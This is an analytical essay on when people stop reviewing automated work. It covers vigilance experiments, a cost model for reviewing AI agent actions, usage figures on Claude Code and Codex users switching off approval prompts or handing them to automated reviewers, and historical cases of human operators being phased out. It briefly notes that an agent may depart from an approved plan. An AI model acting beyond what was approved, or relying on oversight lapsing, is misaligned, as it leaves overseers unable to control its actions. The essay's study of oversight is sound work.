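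Trainees who watched for 90 minutes without a break got worse at spotting missing flashes. Those who rested for ten minutes after each of the first two half-hours kept detecting them at a high, almost constant rate, even when only one flash in 2,400 was missing. The rarity of faults alone therefore doesn't prevent good monitoring, at least when the fault is obvious and the monitor has nothing else to do.

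Rests raise the cost of a $3 review to $3.67, because the firm pays for 110 minutes to get 90 minutes of review. By the break-even rule, the rests make review worthwhile over a wider range of reliability if they raise the detection rate by more than about 22%, for instance from 60% to 74%. A break in Mackworth's clock test might not achieve that, if it could recover a loss of only 10%.

Pairs of trainees who could talk about the lamps performed at a high level for the full 90 minutes, but pairs who could talk about anything except the lamps declined much as people working alone did. The successful pairs also had an advantage because Bergum and Lehr scored them jointly. Two people who each independently catch 60% of faults will together catch 84%, but their combined wages are twice as high.

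Supervision by an officer was one of the three most effective measures, ahead of cash rewards and feedback. Bergum and Lehr took this as a sign that the decline is mainly motivational. Anthropic's testers, who had no officer in the room, missed most of the dangerous commands even though they also knew they were being evaluated.

Misses due to rarity have been harder to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes later experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only remedy that increased the detection of rare targets was short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether they had been right. It also raised false alarms, as the signal detection model would predict if people had merely become more willing to report a target.

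A firm could do something similar to the bursts by planting errors in the reviewer's queue and revealing them afterwards. Older research also supports this. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who train with frequent signals do better later, even once signals are rare. Suppose an agent makes one error in 1,000 actions and the firm adds one planted error for every 50 real actions. Errors then make up about 2% of what the reviewer sees instead of 0.1%, and the firm pays for only 2% more reviews.

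Planted errors also let a firm measure its reviewers' detection rate, which it otherwise has to guess. If the true rate is about 80%, about 62 planted errors are enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points. At $3 a review, that costs $186, far less than it can cost to show that an agent is reliable enough to work without review.

The firm will overestimate its reviewers if the planted errors are more obvious than the agent's real mistakes, or of a different kind. Results from the baggage-screening game also suggest that practice on common errors may not carry over to rare ones. Writing convincing planted errors takes skill, and the firm must make sure that one never runs if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic's vendor prevented this by changing only the text on the screen.

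Training can produce more lasting gains when the target is always the same. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then held steady throughout the watch. Similar practice could probably teach a reviewer to spot a command that deletes a whole directory. It is less likely to help with false assumptions in a financial model, which look different every time.

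### Whether the decline is a human limit

The decline in performance during a watch depends mostly on how an employer organises the work, since short rests prevented it in the lamp experiments. Complacency also depends on how the work is organised, because it disappeared when people had only the machine to watch. The rarity of errors comes closest to setting a fixed limit. Reviewers can catch more of the rare errors by becoming more suspicious, but they will then refuse more good work, unless better tools or more expertise make the errors easier to recognise. None of these experiments tested a rested, undistracted expert reviewing long and varied work from an agent that is right 99.9% of the time, so how well such a person would do is unknown.

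Firms that keep detection high lose much of what they hope to gain from agents, because a reviewer who watches one agent and takes regular rests can't supervise nine others. But the extra expense can be worthwhile. A rested, undistracted reviewer who costs $3.67 per action and catches 80% of $500 errors is worth paying for until the agent's reliability reaches about 99.1%, compared with 96% for a distracted reviewer who costs $3 and catches 15%.

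## How often users of AI agents remove approval steps

Anthropic's testers had to answer every permission prompt, but people who use an agent for their own work can remove most prompts. Since early 2026, the makers of programming agents have published figures on how often users do this.

A user can switch off all approval prompts for a session or write a rule that always allows a certain kind of command. The agent's maker can confine it to a sandbox (a restricted part of the computer where it may act freely) or have an automated check answer the prompts. Companies count these methods separately and in different units, such as users, sessions, prompts or tokens, so similar percentages may measure quite different behaviour.

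### Claude Code users in early 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic published the first large set of figures on how often users remove approval steps. It measured the share of Claude Code sessions run on full auto-approve, with no manual approval, among people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. The share rose gradually from roughly 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign that trust accumulates with experience.

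But heavy users may have differed from the start. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. For example, four-fifths of new users might auto-approve in 10% of their sessions and one-fifth in 60%, for an average of 20%. If the second group made up three-fifths of the people who reached 750 sessions, the average among those people would be 40%, even if nobody had changed their habits. Anthropic also points out that the default at the time required approval for every action, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet.

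Interruptions rose with experience too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in around 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, stating in a heading that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

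A rough calculation favours Anthropic's view. If a turn raises seven prompts and the user refuses 3% of them, the rate Anthropic reported in August, about 19% of turns include a refusal. Users who move another 20% of their sessions to auto-approve then give up about four refusals per hundred turns, and interruptions rose by the same amount. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds and probably raise fewer than seven prompts, which would mean fewer lost refusals, so experienced users may step in at least as often as newcomers. However, an interruption, unlike a refusal, may come too late to prevent an action.

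Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users' reasons for interrupting match the average, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. About 11% of these stops were requests for approval or confirmation. Such requests can restore an approval step that the user's settings have removed, though Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

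Anthropic's main evidence that growing capability wasn't the only cause of growing autonomy is the length of the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected sharp jumps if capability alone were responsible. After mid-January, these turns got somewhat shorter. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that people returning from the holidays may also have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, the measure can change with the mix of users and tasks, even if each person's trust in the agent stays the same.

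Anthropic reported that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the argument that people delegate more as agents become more reliable. But staff who checked just as closely would also intervene less if the agent made fewer mistakes, so the fall doesn't establish that they were checking less.

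### Human involvement in business agents

Anthropic's February study also covers agents that other companies build on its models through its API, which lets their software call Claude. Anthropic had Claude estimate how closely people were involved in 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single uses of outside software, such as a search or a file edit). About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

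Anthropic checked these labels by hand and found that Claude's labels of no human involvement were nearly always right, but that some of its labels of involvement were wrong. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the involvement visible in the transcripts. A company might also review the work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. If people kept or dropped review according to reliability alone, they would be involved more often in complex tasks, because agents usually fail more often at them. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people are dropping review because of its cost, which is what worries Catalini and colleagues. The gap may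 also arise because complex tasks come from more experienced users, or because some are automated security tests that no person was meant to supervise.

At a rate of 0.8%, about one action in 125 is irreversible, and an agent can take that many actions in an afternoon. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls, partly because coding agents make many small edits. If none of the coding actions were irreversible, the rate for all other work would be about 1.6%. The published totals don't show whether a person saw the irreversible actions before they happened.

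A 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, also found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. The survey predates most of the changes described below.

Other products have no approval step to remove. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, finds that chat assistants mostly work turn by turn, while agents that operate a web browser offer few chances to intervene during a task. Perplexity's Comet and the agent from Browser Use gave users no way to get involved once a task had started. Only five of the 30 agents offered a "watch mode" for overseeing critical actions as they happen. Someone who moves a task from a chat assistant to one of these browser agents gives up a lot of control without changing any setting.

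### Codex and the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's figures from April 2026 show that few actions by its programming agent, Codex, reach a person even when the user leaves approval on. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands. It must ask before doing anything beyond those limits, such as connecting to a network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user.

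OpenAI had just released a mode called Auto-review, in which a second AI agent answers those 720 requests. In the snapshot, it approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Auto-review therefore cut interruptions from 720 to three, a 240-fold reduction, close to the roughly 200-fold reduction OpenAI states for this mode. The sandbox had already prevented 9,280 possible prompts, about thirteen times as many as Auto-review did. A firm that wants fewer interruptions can therefore widen the sandbox without anyone appearing to have switched approval off.

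The 99% figure is the automated reviewer's approval rate. Trębacz and colleagues measured it on requests from March 2026 that users had already approved, so it indicates how rarely the reviewer blocks something a user would allow, not how many requests users refuse.

Before Auto-review, users could avoid approval requests by switching to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox, or by writing rules that allowed certain commands in advance. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python", and a Python program can do almost anything. One user's settings gave Codex standing permission to launch another Codex run in "yolo" mode, which skips approvals. These users work at a leading AI company, so ignorance of the risks is probably not the main reason.

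By the end of April, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. An agent that runs unattended for hours uses far more tokens than one that keeps stopping, so a minority of staff or sessions could account for this share.

Johnston and colleagues tracked what people delegated to Codex until June 2026, but did not measure what they approved. The share of individual users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% for users in other organisations and 16.5% for people with personal accounts.

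Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption depends on more than what the models can do, because it differs between places where the same model is available. They attribute the differences to access to files and systems, management expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for reviewing the output. OpenAI's staff also face no limits on how much AI they use. So the same rise in reliability may greatly increase delegation in one firm and barely change it in another, which would make any common threshold less distinct.

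### Settings files and a new default

By August 2026, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post on how it built auto mode put the figure at 93%, so the refusal rate appears to have fallen by more than half. Better models may have proposed fewer bad commands. But if the users who still saw prompts were reading them closely, they should have refused a growing share, because people who always allow routine commands see prompts only for less routine ones, and the least careful users are probably the most likely to turn prompts off. The two figures may not cover the same users or kinds of prompt, so the comparison is only suggestive.

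According to Anthropic's August figures, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that allowed some shell commands to run without approval. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. If these are shares of all active users, as the total suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule set hardly any limits. A careful user following the break-even rule would allow harmless commands and keep approval for dangerous ones, but most of these users seem to have removed approval for both.

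The share of users with such a rule was growing fast but steadily, by roughly one percentage point a week. At that pace, it would have gone from zero to half in about a year.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses all permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure is easy to over-interpret because a user who clicks once, even on a harmless command, is counted from then on. Someone with a 1% chance of clicking in any session would have about a 63% chance of having clicked at least once after a hundred sessions.

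The share of sessions that begin with approval prompts off is a better guide to everyday practice. In August it was 25%, near the lower end of the range from February, when new users auto-approved about 20% of their sessions and very experienced users over 40%. This doesn't show that six months of better models changed little, because the February figures separate users by experience, while the August figure averages over all users, and a fast-growing product has many newcomers. The August figure also leaves out sessions in which users turned prompts off after starting.

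Anthropic's new default took effect on 14 August for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had chosen a different mode in their settings kept it. Business customers on enterprise plans or using Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

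New users who keep the new default rarely see an approval prompt. Manual approval returns if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A sudden drop in human approvals in mid-August would therefore be weak evidence that users trust agents more.

For other users, auto mode means more checking. Those who had been bypassing all permissions get an automated check for the first time when they switch to it. Auto mode also ignores very broad rules that users wrote, because commands that matched them would never reach the check. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because engineers tired of prompts were starting to bypass the checks entirely. Since mid-May, the automated check has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

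Some employers decided for their staff. Garner Health, a health-care company, used central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. At Adobe and at Nuro, a self-driving company, agents work in auto mode and engineers then review the finished pull requests. Anthropic chose these customers as success stories, so they aren't typical, but they show managers replacing approval of each action with review of the result.

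The staggered timetable makes it possible to measure how much the default matters. If few business users had opted in by mid-August while nearly all individual users stayed in the mode Anthropic gave them, inertia would explain most of the difference. The share of people who switch back to manual approval would also be informative, because switching takes effort.

The October extension applies the new default beyond programming, but most of the evidence comes from programmers. They can test an agent's code before releasing it and use version control to restore earlier files. Anthropic warned in February that users may be slower to stop approving each action in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking the output can take as much expertise as producing it. Its figures from Claude Code are therefore a poor guide to how quickly office workers would choose to give up approval.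 A default can remove the prompts before those workers have learned to trust the agent.

### Review after the agent has finished

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't come from an AI company. It contains almost 18,000 programming sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and the rest from Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and several others. The figures here come from the September 2026 version.

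Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers. In another 45.7%, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. These developers objected in about half of all turns, so they were still paying attention to the results. However, a language model labelled the turns, and many of the objections were ordinary complaints that a program didn't work, which people can make without looking at the commands the agent ran.

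*SWE-chat* also contradicts Anthropic in finding that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. If that is typical, users who remove approval steps can't count on the agent's questions to replace them.

In 41% of sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that developers kept, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in the most recent months. Developers kept 65% of what the agent wrote in these sessions, compared with 56% when both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better output or less scrutiny. Less scrutiny seems at least as likely, because vibe-coded work introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves.

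The developers in *SWE-chat* were early adopters who volunteered to publish their sessions. The collection also grew quickly over the eight months, so part of the rise in vibe coding may come from new developers joining rather than existing ones changing their habits. However, the trend remained after Baumann and colleagues adjusted statistically for differences between groups.

Estimates of how often a second person reviews an agent's finished work vary widely. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index still under development, found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 merged pull requests from agents in larger public projects. Another snapshot from Amplifying found none for 54.5% of 268. With samples this small, the difference between them is weak evidence of any change in behaviour. Both figures are below the 61% with no recorded review in the much larger collection of agents' pull requests described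 earlier, which included unmerged pull requests.

Large companies seem to keep the approval step more consistently. GitHub runs agents that look for structural problems in its own code and propose fixes. According to *GitHub's agents refactor its code. Humans merged 79%* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, people merge 76% to 79% of these proposals, and every merge still requires a person's approval. The changes are tiny, so each review is quick.

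Google has kept human review as it has delegated more coding to AI. The AI-generated share of its new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and has since reached 75%, and human developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. If Google produces as much new code as it did in October 2024, its developers now have three times as much AI-written code to review.

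Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, from the same month, reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure measures how much help the agents need, which is closer to a measure of reliability than of review. People may still have checked the other 12%, because a reviewer can approve a change without having steered it. Someone who steers an agent with a few instructions may also never read its code.

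### What people object to

People object much more often when they judge a larger piece of work, as these figures from different products suggest.

| What the person judges | Share refused or disputed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One permission prompt in Claude Code | 3% | Anthropic |
| A pull request from GitHub's own agents | 21–24% not merged | Hyrax |
| A plan in Claude Code | 39% | Anthropic |
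| The agent's latest work in a public project | 46%, excluding interruptions | Baumann and colleagues |

Users may reject plans more often than prompts for single actions because they read plans carefully and click through prompts, but also because a plan contains many decisions and they may object to any one of them. Someone who objects to 3% of individual actions, each independently of the others, would object to about 39% of plans that bundle sixteen actions. The higher rejection rate for plans is therefore weaker evidence of careful reading than it first appears. People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

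Even so, asking users to approve plans is more efficient, because one plan would produce about as many objections as sixteen prompts but interrupt the user only once. However, the agent may later depart from the plan and take actions nobody has approved.

### A gradual rise that may hide sudden switches

In the published totals, people remove approval steps gradually. Auto-approval rises slowly with experience, the longest turns lengthened smoothly across several model releases, and the share of users with allow-rules grew by about a percentage point a week. None of these series stays flat for a long time and then changes sharply, as it would if users all removed approval steps at the same level of reliability. The one abrupt change came from Anthropic's decision about the default. The company partly justified it by the failings of human reviewers, so it wasn't simply a response to the agent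 becoming more reliable.

Individual behaviour looks more abrupt than the totals. In 25% of sessions in *SWE-chat*, the agent wrote none of the code that developers kept, and in 41% it wrote virtually all of it. Only about a third fell in between. Similarly, people who write an allow-rule tend to allow nearly everything. Huang and colleagues' model predicts roughly this pattern, which is consistent with the smooth totals if people switch at different times.

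The two extremes may reflect different tasks rather than different levels of trust. A developer who asks an agent to explain some old code will keep no code written by the agent, while one who asks for a new program may keep all of it. *SWE-chat* also records who wrote the code, which isn't the same as who approved the agent's actions.

It isn't yet clear from the published records which explanation is right. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, which is too few to track changes in a person's habits. *SWE-chat* averages about 25 sessions per project and is still growing. It may already have enough data on its most active developers to show whether they delegate a little more each month or switch within a week.

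## How human operators disappeared from lifts, telephone exchanges, trains and cockpits

Published records of how people use AI agents go back little more than a year, which is too short to show how long employers keep paying people to attend a machine after it can run without them. The history of older machines covers much longer periods. Lift attendants, telephone operators, locomotive firemen and flight engineers all lost their jobs to automation, and we know roughly when each machine could run without its operator and when the operator left.

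### Lifts

A lift attendant worked the doors and stopped the car level with each floor. According to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, engineers developed the first lifts without attendants between the 1890s and the early 1900s, for private houses and small apartment buildings. Busy office buildings needed machinery that could handle many calls at once. In the second part of that history, Gray writes that a team at the manufacturer Otis completed one of the first automatic traffic control systems in early 1925. Systems that could run a whole bank of office lifts without attendants reached the market around 1950.

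According to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*, attendants stayed as lifts became more automatic because they still had essential tasks to perform and because they made passengers feel safe. Gizmodo quotes Gray on early passengers who walked into an unattended lift, looked around and walked straight back out to ask where the operator was.

In September 1945, New York's lift attendants went on strike. Thousands of workers were still idle on the fifth day, when the War Labor Board persuaded both sides to accept arbitration, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945). Gizmodo puts the cost at $100 million in lost taxes and treats the strike as the turning point. *The Strike That Automated Passenger Lifts* claims that the strike led manufacturers to start work on unattended lifts, but Gray's dates contradict this.

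Attendants also kept working for many years after the strike. In a 1963 news report republished by Real Time 1960s, their union's president said New York had 10,000 attendants, down from 35,000 in 1950. That is a fall of about 9% a year. The strike probably made landlords keener to automate, but each had to refit a building first. After the refit, a landlord could dismiss all the building's attendants at about the same time, so the gradual decline across the city may have consisted of sudden cuts at individual buildings.

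By 1950, landlords could point to half a century of unattended lifts in small buildings as evidence that the machines were safe. Passengers pressed the buttons themselves. Interlocks kept the car from moving while a door was open, which had been the attendant's most important safety task, and passengers could use an emergency button or a telephone if something went wrong. None of this replaced the attendant as a witness. The 1963 report describes young women who refused to board an empty car, and some newer buildings had installed television cameras.

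### Telephone exchanges

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging cables into a switchboard. Inventors had built a mechanical switch to do this by the 1880s, but AT&T, which ran most of the US network, began to replace its operators only in the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why the change took nearly a century. Operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, so the company stood to save a lot in wages.

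In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross find that nearly everything else AT&T did depended on its telephone operators. The company had to adapt its business and the new switches to each other before it could automate. Even then, they show, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the technology improved and service areas grew. AT&T mechanised over half of the US network between 1920 and 1940.

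The break-even rule for human review leaves out this kind of fixed cost. In the earlier example with a 99.9% reliable agent, the firm lost $2.60 on each $3 review. If the firm must spend $1 million to reorganise its work before it can drop the review, it recovers the money after about 385,000 unreviewed actions. A large company would then stop reviewing long before a small one that uses the same agent.

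Callers took over part of the operators' work by dialling numbers themselves, and AT&T kept operators for long-distance calls and enquiries. The company faced little competition in most places, so competition can't have been essential to automation. The savings on wages were enough to persuade AT&T to automate, though it did so slowly.

### Firemen and metro drivers

A fireman on a steam locomotive shovelled coal and tended the boiler. Diesel locomotives don't burn coal, so firemen lost their main task as US railways switched to diesel between the 1930s and the 1950s. They stayed because their union had negotiated a 1937 agreement that kept them on most diesels. The union argued that a fireman kept a lookout and could help if the driver fell ill.

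In 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national strike, and the arbitrators let the railways abolish about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard work. The dispute continued until a 1972 settlement, which phased out most of the remaining jobs as people left. The role lasted a quarter of a century or more after its main task had gone, mainly because of labour agreements rather than doubts about whether diesels worked.

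City railways have been slower to remove drivers. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since 1968, but an operator still sits in the cab, closes the doors and starts the train. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983. Paris converted its oldest line to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012, and had to fit doors along the platform edges to keep people off the track. Staff in a control room now supervise the trains.

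Other cities have had decades of evidence from those driverless lines, yet most older metro lines still have drivers. The expense of rebuilding the platforms and signals of a working railway probably delays the change more than doubts about the machines do.

### The third seat in the cockpit

An airliner's flight engineer monitored the engines, fuel and other systems, so the job was closer to human review than a lift attendant's or telephone operator's. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) trace its US history in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*. From 1948, regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner certified for a takeoff weight of more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 they replaced the weight limit with criteria based on the crew's workload. They approved two-pilot crews for the DC-9, a short-haul jet, that year and for the Boeing 737 in 1967.

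Airlines flying the same aircraft, the 737, dropped the third crew member at very different times. Federal arbitrators gave United's pilots a three-person crew in 1970. A year later, an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly with two because it operated in fair weather and light traffic. Another arbitrator required three at Wien, an Alaskan airline, in 1973. Frontier's pilots accepted two in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike when the company cut the crew to two in 1977, and a presidential board persuaded them to accept the change in 1979. United kept three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

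These airlines flew in different conditions, but contracts and arbitrators account for much of the spread of more than a decade. *Aviation's Safeguard*, from the pilots' union ALPA, states that Boeing required three people on the first 737s, partly because of union policy, but McLucas and colleagues record that the regulator had certified the aircraft for two.

In 1980 regulators approved a new version of the DC-9 for two pilots, and the union objected. President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute, and it examined 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had attributed 74 of them at least partly to the crew. Crews of two had 1.46 such accidents per million departures, compared with 1.73 for crews of three. Per million flight hours, crews of two had the higher rate, 1.58 compared with 0.96, because crews of three flew longer trips. Neither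 difference was statistically significant.

By then, jets with two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures over 14 years. McLucas and colleagues called the two safety records statistically indistinguishable and judged two-person crews at least as safe. The accident figures support the first conclusion but do not establish the second. With only 74 crew-related accidents to compare, even a rate about a third higher for two-person crews could have gone unnoticed.

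Some evidence favoured a third crew member. Crews of two appeared to report more departures from their assigned altitude than crews of three. When crews of three reported a near miss that they had seen in time, the third person had spotted the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. But three equally watchful people would each be first about a third of the time, so the pilots might well have seen it a moment later on their own. The reports were also voluntary, and the task force often had to infer the size of the crew.

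The task force concluded in July 1981 that safety didn't justify a third crew member on the DC-9 or the planned Boeing 757 and 767. According to Key.Aero, Eastern Air Lines, the 757's first customer, had agreed under union pressure to keep the flight engineer. After the report, new airliners no longer had the position, and flight engineers remained mostly on older long-haul jets until airlines retired those jets. Screens and automatic warnings took over much of the monitoring, and the two pilots did the rest.

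### Robotaxis

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving car and takes over if the car makes a mistake, so the whole job is human review. Waymo began testing some cars without safety drivers in Arizona in 2017 and opened a fully driverless service to the public there in October 2020. Salvador (2026) reports in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* that more than 20 cities worldwide had paid services without safety drivers by March 2026. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

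Waymo still employs people who help its cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,000 by October and that the company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, a fleet of that size would need about 470 agents on duty.

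Waymo's cars were providing over 400,000 rides a week in February, so the agents had at most about 1.8 minutes for each ride. By the fan-out formula for supervising robots, a ratio of 43 vehicles to one agent would allow each vehicle about one minute of attention in every 43. The vehicles probably need less than that, because agents must have spare time in case several cars need help at once.

The remote agents answer questions when a car requests help, but they don't watch any vehicle continuously, so they won't hear about a mistake that the car hasn't detected. A safety driver could notice that the car was about to make such a mistake. Much of the human review that safety drivers provided has therefore gone.

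Remote helpers can also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Markey, who wants tighter rules for the industry, asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a high ratio of vehicles to staff means that the cars drive well or that the staff answer quickly.

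Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. They did so partly because of concerns about taxi drivers' jobs. After they relaxed the rule, the Chinese company Pony.ai reported 20 vehicles per operator in early 2025 and aimed for 30 by the end of the year.

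Other workers clean, repair and retrieve the cars. Salvador describes a 2024 model by Kaplan and colleagues in which replacing taxis with robotaxis cuts frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. These estimates are for a hypothetical switch, but they are a better guide to the savings than the 43-to-one ratio, which leaves out all workers except remote agents.

### Roles that survived or came back

Large airliners have kept two pilots. UK law requires at least two on public transport aircraft above 5,700 kg, and *Single-pilot airline operations* notes that this requirement is in legislation, so a regulator can't simply waive it.

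Manufacturers have proposed a limited change that would let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, concluded in 2025 that researchers couldn't sufficiently demonstrate that this is as safe with current cockpits as having two pilots at the controls. EASA now plans to develop new cockpit technology and first see whether it improves safety in flights with two pilots at the controls.

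*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) identifies several things that a second pilot does and a machine can't yet do as well. In one simulator scenario, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. A pilot notices that a colleague has become incapacitated within about 90 seconds on average, and existing sensors aren't accurate enough to match this. A sleeping pilot is a poor substitute for an alert one in an emergency, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking.

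Rutten and colleagues also expect the change to bring airlines no economic benefit for now. Airlines would have to pay for new systems and training, and the researchers assume that limits on pilots' duty hours would stay the same. The expected benefit could change if regulators relaxed those limits, since a third pilot makes long flights more expensive.

The second pilot recently returned to some small jets. For about 40 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exempted certain Cessna Citation jets from needing one. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the FAA ended the exemption in September 2026, affecting roughly 1,250 aircraft. The German article *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions. Flying alone may have been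 safe enough for pilots who met those conditions.

US policy on freight train crew sizes has changed direction more than once. In 2013 a runaway oil train, which its only crew member had parked for the night, killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The US railway regulator proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, while conceding that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019. In 2024 it issued a similar rule, with exceptions, even though US railways had finished installing an automatic braking system on their main routes since the withdrawal.

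Sedasys was a medical device that gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations, a job that usually requires an anaesthesia specialist. US regulators rejected it in 2010 and approved it in 2013, but only for light sedation of healthy adults, and only where a specialist was immediately available to help. Anaesthetists had opposed it. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, stopped selling it in 2016 because few hospitals had bought it. A hospital saves much less by taking the specialist out of the room if it must still keep one nearby.

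### What set the date

The table compares when each machine became available with when the operator's role disappeared. The dates are approximate. Early machines were often less reliable than later ones, so the delay between a machine becoming reliable enough and the role disappearing was shorter than the dates suggest.

| Role | Machine available | When the role went | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
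| Lift attendant | 1900 in small buildings, 1950 in busy offices | 1950s to 1970s | Refitting, passengers' unease |
| Telephone operator, local calls | 1880s to 1890s | 1920s to 1970s | Fixed costs, dependence on other work |
| Locomotive fireman, US | 1930s to 1940s | 1960s to 1980s | Union agreements, state laws |
| Metro driver | 1968 to 1983 | Still common on older lines | Rebuilding, labour agreements |
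| Flight engineer, short-haul jets | 1965 | 1965 to early 1980s | Union contracts |
| Robotaxi safety driver | About 2020 | From 2020, city by city | Permits, testing in each city |

Reliability seems to have been necessary for removing operators in most of these cases, but it rarely determined when they left. Lift attendants in offices and flight engineers on short-haul jets disappeared within about 10 to 25 years of a suitable machine becoming available, while telephone operators took much longer. Robotaxi safety drivers are the exception, since Waymo removed them from some cars as soon as it considered the cars ready.

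Wages help explain that speed. According to Salvador, the driver can account for more than half the cost of a conventional taxi ride, so a robotaxi company that keeps a safety driver saves little and must also pay for expensive equipment. An airline, by contrast, spreads the cost of a pilot over a hundred or more passengers. But wages can't explain the differences between airlines that flew the same 737.

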